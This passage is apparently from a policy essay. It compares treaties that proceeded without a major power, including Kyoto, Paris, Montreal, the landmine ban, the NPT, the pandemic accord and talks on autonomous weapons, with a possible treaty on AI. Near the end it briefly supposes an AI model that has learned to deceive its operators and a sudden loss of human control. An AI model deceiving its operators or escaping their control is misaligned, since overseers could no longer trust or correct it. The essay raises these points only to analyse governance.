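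That reply only works if governments are prepared to use access to their markets as leverage, and so far few besides the EU have done so. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on very large models and requires big foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Australia's plan to make companies report rogue agents immediately would be a good rule for other countries to copy. Complying would cost an honest company very little, so few would leave a market over it, and the US government would find it hard to justify tariffs on a country for requiring companies to tell it when it has been hacked.

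## Treaties that went ahead without a major power

Governments have often concluded treaties that a major power refused to join, and several are old enough for researchers to have measured the results. A government may stay out because it denies the danger, rejects the remedy or objects to the forum where the others want to settle the matter. Most absent powers have objected to the remedy. Fewer have denied the danger outright, and the clearest earlier example is Trump's position on climate change.

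People mostly remember the treaties that went ahead, so treaties seem a little more successful than they are. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and it failed.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries and none for developing ones. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, two months after taking office. He objected mainly to the treaty itself, writing in *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (Bush, 2001) that it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. In the same letter he referred to "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about climate change, according to edie's *Bush performs U-turn on power plant emissions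 policy*, but he also wrote that he took the issue very seriously.

George W. Bush's refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol nearly stopped it. The protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 per cent and Australia, which also stayed out, for 2 per cent, which left about 62. Either Russia or Japan could now prevent the treaty from taking effect, because the other countries could reach only about 44 per cent without Russia's 17, and about 53 without Japan's share of between 8 and 9.

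After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Japan and Russia could demand more in return for joining. In talks later that year, the other governments let both countries count generous amounts of carbon absorbed by their forests towards their targets. Russia then waited until the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. It ratified the protocol in November 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February.

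Two economists later tried to measure whether ratifying had made any difference. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, compared a country's emissions at home with its carbon footprint, which also counts the carbon emitted abroad to make its imports and leaves out the carbon emitted at home to make its exports:

footprint = home emissions + carbon in imports − carbon in exports

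Suppose a country emits 100 units of carbon at home and its imports contain 20 more units than its exports, giving it a footprint of 120. If it closes a steelworks and buys the same steel from a country outside the treaty, its home emissions might fall to 93 while its net carbon imports rise to 27. Its official record would improve, but its footprint would still be 120.

*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011), a working paper by Aichele and Felbermayr, covers 40 countries that produce more than 80 per cent of the world's emissions. Between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007, emissions per person grew by an average of 4 per cent in countries with Kyoto commitments and 20 per cent in the others. This comparison is misleading if countries that already expected low emissions were more willing to sign, so Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which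 countries would ratify. Governments that support one multilateral treaty tend to support others, and joining a war-crimes court should not in itself affect a country's emissions.

They estimated that Kyoto commitments cut domestic emissions to about 7 per cent below what they would otherwise have been. They found no effect on carbon footprints, and net carbon imports rose by about 14 percentage points as a share of domestic emissions. They concluded that the protocol had "at best no effect" on emissions worldwide. In their later paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, they examined trade between particular countries and found that commitments raised the carbon content of imports from uncommitted countries by about 8 per cent.

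This is the best measurement of leakage from a treaty that a major power refused, but its data end in 2007, a year before the targets began to apply. China also joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports would have grown enormously even without a climate treaty. Aichele and Felbermayr allowed for China in their calculations, but 40 countries are not many for separating its effect from Kyoto's. Simpler calculations also suggest leakage. According to Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations' Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods*, Europe cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 6 per cent between 1990 and 2008, but by only 1 per cent once trade is included. American emissions rose by 17 per cent.

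Leakage also depended on the treaty's design. Kyoto limited emissions within a country's borders but not those from producing its imports. Since January 2026 the EU has made importers of steel, cement and some other goods liable for the carbon emitted in making them. Its AI Act is closer to this import rule than to Kyoto, so a developer cannot escape it just by moving a data centre abroad.

### Paris

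Governments designed the Paris Agreement of 2015 to be easy to join. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States still left twice. Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden reversed it three months later. The second took effect on 27 January 2026. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that the agreement had wasted taxpayers' money and "stifled economic growth".

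Trump has also called climate change a hoax, as Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* notes, and his government is leaving the UN climate convention that underlies the Paris Agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) dates that exit to 2027. This is the closest political parallel to AI because he rejects the danger, the remedy and the forum.

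No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris agreement. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) reports that even Argentina stayed, although its president, Javier Milei, is an ideological ally of Trump. Staying in requires fairly little of a government, so this is better evidence that the agreement is durable than that its members are making sacrifices.

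UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would undo about 0.1°C of progress on limiting warming. It projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully delivered their national pledges. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reported that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70 per cent of the combined increase in all the countries where emissions grew.

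Yet the longer trend is fairly encouraging. CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement* reports that current national plans, if carried out, would lead to just over 2.5°C of warming, compared with projections of more than 4°C before the Paris Agreement. The agreement is not the only reason for the improvement. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) notes that solar capacity has grown seven times faster than people expected when governments adopted the agreement, and cheap panels appeal to countries whether or not they have signed it.

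The official measure of the gap between countries' climate promises and what their policies would achieve appeared to narrow in 2026. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that this was largely because researchers had removed the American pledge from the calculation. Measures of how well governments keep their promises on AI are likely to have the same problem, because a government that makes no promises can't be counted as breaking them.

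The United States sent no delegation to the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, and the remaining countries still failed to reach an overall deal. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* calls the outcome the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. Governments did adopt decisions on several separate subjects, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Climate talks include oil producers, and a coalition on AI would likewise include countries with an economic stake in the outcome, such as those that depend on selling chips or hosting data centres.

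A power outside a treaty can also pressure the countries still cooperating. Newsmax reports that the US administration warned of tariffs on countries that support carbon taxes on shipping. In October 2025, after American threats, a majority of governments at the International Maritime Organization voted to postpone a decision on such a tax for a year. This pressure was much harder for cooperating countries to deal with than the American absence from Kyoto.

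### The ozone layer

The United States helped lead the negotiation of the 1987 Montreal Protocol. China and India were the large countries that stayed out at first. They used only a few per cent of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, but their use could grow because hundreds of millions of their people did not yet own a refrigerator. Neither government denied the danger, but both thought it unfair that rich countries had done the damage and now expected poor ones to pay for substitutes.

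In response, the members banned CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990, and later stopped exporting CFCs to them and buying their products that contained CFCs. In 1990 the members also agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991, and India and South Korea joined in 1992. South Korea, which exported many appliances and cars, joined partly because of the trade limits. Because the trade limits and the fund arrived at about the same time, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to these countries' decisions. Barrett recommends combining the two for countries that do damage but have little interest of their own in preventing it.

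Every UN member now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it originally covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. Circumstances favoured the treaty, since few companies made CFCs and the largest producers could sell the replacements. Murdoch and Sandler's 1997 study, cited in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, found that signatories were cutting CFC emissions well before the protocol took effect.

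Trade limits worked there because China and India needed the members' markets and technology more than the members needed theirs. With frontier AI, a coalition that threatened trade limits would be threatening to cut itself off from the best models. It would have more leverage by refusing to buy models that fail a test than by imposing an embargo.

### Landmines

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines. In 1996, governments in a UN forum that works by consensus could agree only on weak limits, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside that forum within about a year. The United States joined the talks late, asked for exceptions, above all for mines defending South Korea, and left when the others refused. It accepted that mines go on killing civilians long after a war, but did not accept a total ban as the remedy. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

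For many years the United States acted much like a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, its forces are known to have used only one such munition, in Afghanistan in 2002, and it spent more than any other country on clearing mines. But each president could change the policy. Barack Obama limited use of the weapons to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. In 2024 he agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty.

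Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Monitors recorded over 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, but more than 6,000 in 2024, as new wars spread the weapons. The ban was only partly responsible for the earlier fall, because better clearance, fewer producers and the end of several wars also contributed.

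Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty over the winter of 2025–26. Russia had never joined and was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and its neighbours decided they might need mines too. The American refusal to join had not stopped them from signing up between 2003 and 2012, because they did not expect to fight the United States. A coalition that gave up some military use of AI would be under similar strain if a hostile power kept it.

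### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire them. Two of the five, France and China, stayed out until 1992. China denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly, while France said it would act as if it belonged.

France and China's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did some harm. In the 1970s France sold Iraq a reactor that Israel later bombed, fearing it would help Iraq build a nuclear weapon. American officials have long believed that China gave Pakistan a bomb design. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty's inspections helped limit the spread, as did American and Soviet pressure on allies that were considering building a bomb.

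When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without France and China, those two countries together had well under 1 per cent of the world's warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly all the rest, and both wanted the treaty. It is therefore a poor precedent for a coalition without the United States, but a better one for a bargain between Washington and Beijing that other countries join later.

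The closer parallel is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, adopted by 122 governments in 2017 and in force since 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and none has given up a warhead because of it. Its supporters hope to make the weapons shameful, as the Ottawa treaty did with mines, but this may take generations. Even the NPT's members now find it hard to agree. Their review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

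### Pandemics

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump began to withdraw the United States from the World Health Organization and ended US participation in negotiations on a pandemic treaty. The other members kept negotiating and adopted the Pandemic Agreement that May. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained.

The United States objected mostly to the forum. The text explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations, but this did not bring the Americans back. A similar disclaimer about sovereignty is worth including in an AI agreement for the sake of the governments still negotiating, but it will rarely satisfy a government that objects to the forum itself.

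Governments left their hardest dispute over the WHO pandemic agreement to an annex. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines and medicines in return for sending samples of dangerous pathogens abroad, and the agreement would not open for signature until this was settled. It also needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Drug companies that choose to take part would offer the WHO a fifth of their production during a pandemic. Several of the most important companies are American, so the plan, like the Paris Call on AI, relies partly on firms whose government has withdrawn.

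The United States completed its exit from the WHO in January 2026, which the organisation said would make "both the United States and the world less safe", according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*. Nobody can measure the agreement's effect yet, but it shows that governments can finish a text on a global catastrophe within four months of the largest funder's departure if they have already worked on it for three years.

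### Autonomous weapons

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval, have not gone ahead without the others. In November 2013, governments agreed to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same forum that had failed on landmines. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can prevent a deal. In *UN* (2025), Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of using this rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty.

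The Americans did not deny that autonomous weapons raise problems. After a 2021 conference failed to start treaty negotiations, their delegation said a non-binding text would do more to clarify existing law and encourage responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. That position would suit a government with large arms companies, but it isn't absurd, because a voluntary code that Russia and the United States followed would protect more people than a ban that neither joined.

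Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on the weapons by 166 votes to 3. The resolution set up further discussions but no negotiations, because a few governments, notably the United States, "vigorously opposed" them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The majority could have outvoted the objectors but held back, probably because a treaty without the main military powers looked less useful than another attempt to include them.

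Large majorities in the Assembly can also be misleading about who disagrees. In 2025 it voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although all three had publicly committed to such control in 2022, so they evidently objected to something other than the principle.

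The consensus forum finally reached an agreement on 21 November 2026. Before the conference, Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, and the United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators emerged at half past four on the Saturday morning with a compromise of two years. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

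News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will write the text and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a "nothing burger". Both have a point, because the United States and Russia accepted a shorter deadline than the Americans wanted and left a binding treaty possible, but any member can still block the result in 2028.

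After the failure in 2021, campaigners suggested that willing states agree among themselves and then put pressure on the rest, as they had with mines. Thirteen years of waiting for everyone to agree is a fairly strong argument for doing so. But these weapons may be harder to give up than mines were. Armies had other ways to do most of what antipersonnel mines did, but a country whose enemy has drones that react faster than any human operator may feel it has no alternative.

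### The cases compared

| Treaty or talks | Type of public good | Trade penalties | Absent or objecting power's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Sum | None | United States: 36% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide in 1990 | Home emissions down about 7%, no measured effect on footprints |
| Paris Agreement | Sum | None | United States: roughly a tenth of greenhouse gases | No other country left; about 0.1°C of progress lost |
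| Montreal Protocol | Sum | Yes, along with payments | China and India: a few per cent of CFC use, but set to grow | Both joined; chemicals almost eliminated |
| Ottawa treaty | Sum, with mostly local benefits | None | Russia, China, the United States and others: most remaining stockpiles | Partial American compliance; five members near Russia left |
| NPT | Mostly weakest link | Controls on nuclear exports | France and China: under 1% of warheads in 1970 | Both joined after 22 years; nine nuclear-armed states today |
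| Pandemic Agreement | Weakest link for containment, best shot for vaccines | None | United States: the WHO's largest funder | Text adopted; too early to measure |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Mostly weakest link | None | United States and Russia: leading military developers | No rules after 13 years; drafting due by 2028 |

How well these treaties worked depended largely on how much of the problem the absent power caused. The two clearest successes, on ozone and nuclear weapons, began with the countries responsible for most of the activity as members. When the absent power caused much of the problem, as with Kyoto, the other countries kept the treaty going but achieved much less. Trade penalties probably helped with ozone, but one case is not enough to conclude that they would work elsewhere.

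Governments also change their positions over time. China, India and France joined treaties they had first refused, and the United States returned to the Paris Agreement once before leaving again. If the other countries had waited for agreement, as they did with autonomous weapons, these governments would have had no treaty to join or rejoin.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI is in some ways easier to regulate by treaty than greenhouse gases, because perhaps a dozen companies build frontier models, while billions of people produce emissions. A coalition can talk to every important developer in one afternoon, as Macron more or less did in November, and it does not have to change how people heat their homes. But most of those companies are in the United States, which also has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the top AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel. If an AI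 treaty copied Kyoto's rule and required members with 55 per cent of that computing power, it could not take effect without the United States, because all the other countries together have only about 25 per cent. They could set a lower threshold, but the treaty would then leave out most of the activity it was meant to cover.

AI also changes much faster than treaties do. More than ten years passed between the signing of the Kyoto Protocol and the start of its first target period, and France and China took 22 years to join the NPT. The AI testing institutes published a finding about hacking agents in July 2025, and newer research had overtaken it a year later. Any treaty limit, such as a cap on training compute, might be obsolete before every parliament had ratified it.

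Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty without ratifying it again. If they cannot agree, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the new limits bind every member. They first promised to halve their use of CFCs and later eliminated it. An AI treaty could let members update tests and thresholds in the same way. However, a government that already objects to foreigners writing its rules would find this clause the hardest to accept.

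Verification is the largest practical difference. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan, which didn't require China's permission, helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Similarly, when the US Environmental Protection Agency withheld its emissions data from the UN for the first time, outsiders could still estimate emissions reasonably well from fuel sales and satellites.

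AI laboratories release nothing that drifts across a border for other countries to detect. A large data centre is visible from space and uses as much electricity as a city, so a coalition could roughly estimate how much computing a country has. But it could not tell from outside whether that computing was being used to serve customers or to train a model that had learned to deceive its operators. A thief can also copy a trained model onto a few disks, which no one can do with an enrichment plant. For now, outsiders learn most of what they know from developers, the developers' home governments or the victims of an accident.

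The last difference is that climate damage mostly builds up gradually. Mail & Guardian reports a UN estimate that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Some of the damage, such as melted ice sheets, would be irreversible, but a weak first treaty still leaves time for a better one. Governments learned from Kyoto when they wrote the Paris Agreement, and the ozone layer is healing.

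Some harm from AI would also come gradually. Governments can learn from a hacked health website, or even a serious attack on a power grid, and strengthen their rules afterwards. A lasting loss of control might happen in a single step, leaving them no chance to agree a stronger treaty. How far this weakens the comparison with past treaties depends on whether smaller accidents come first and whether anyone reports them.
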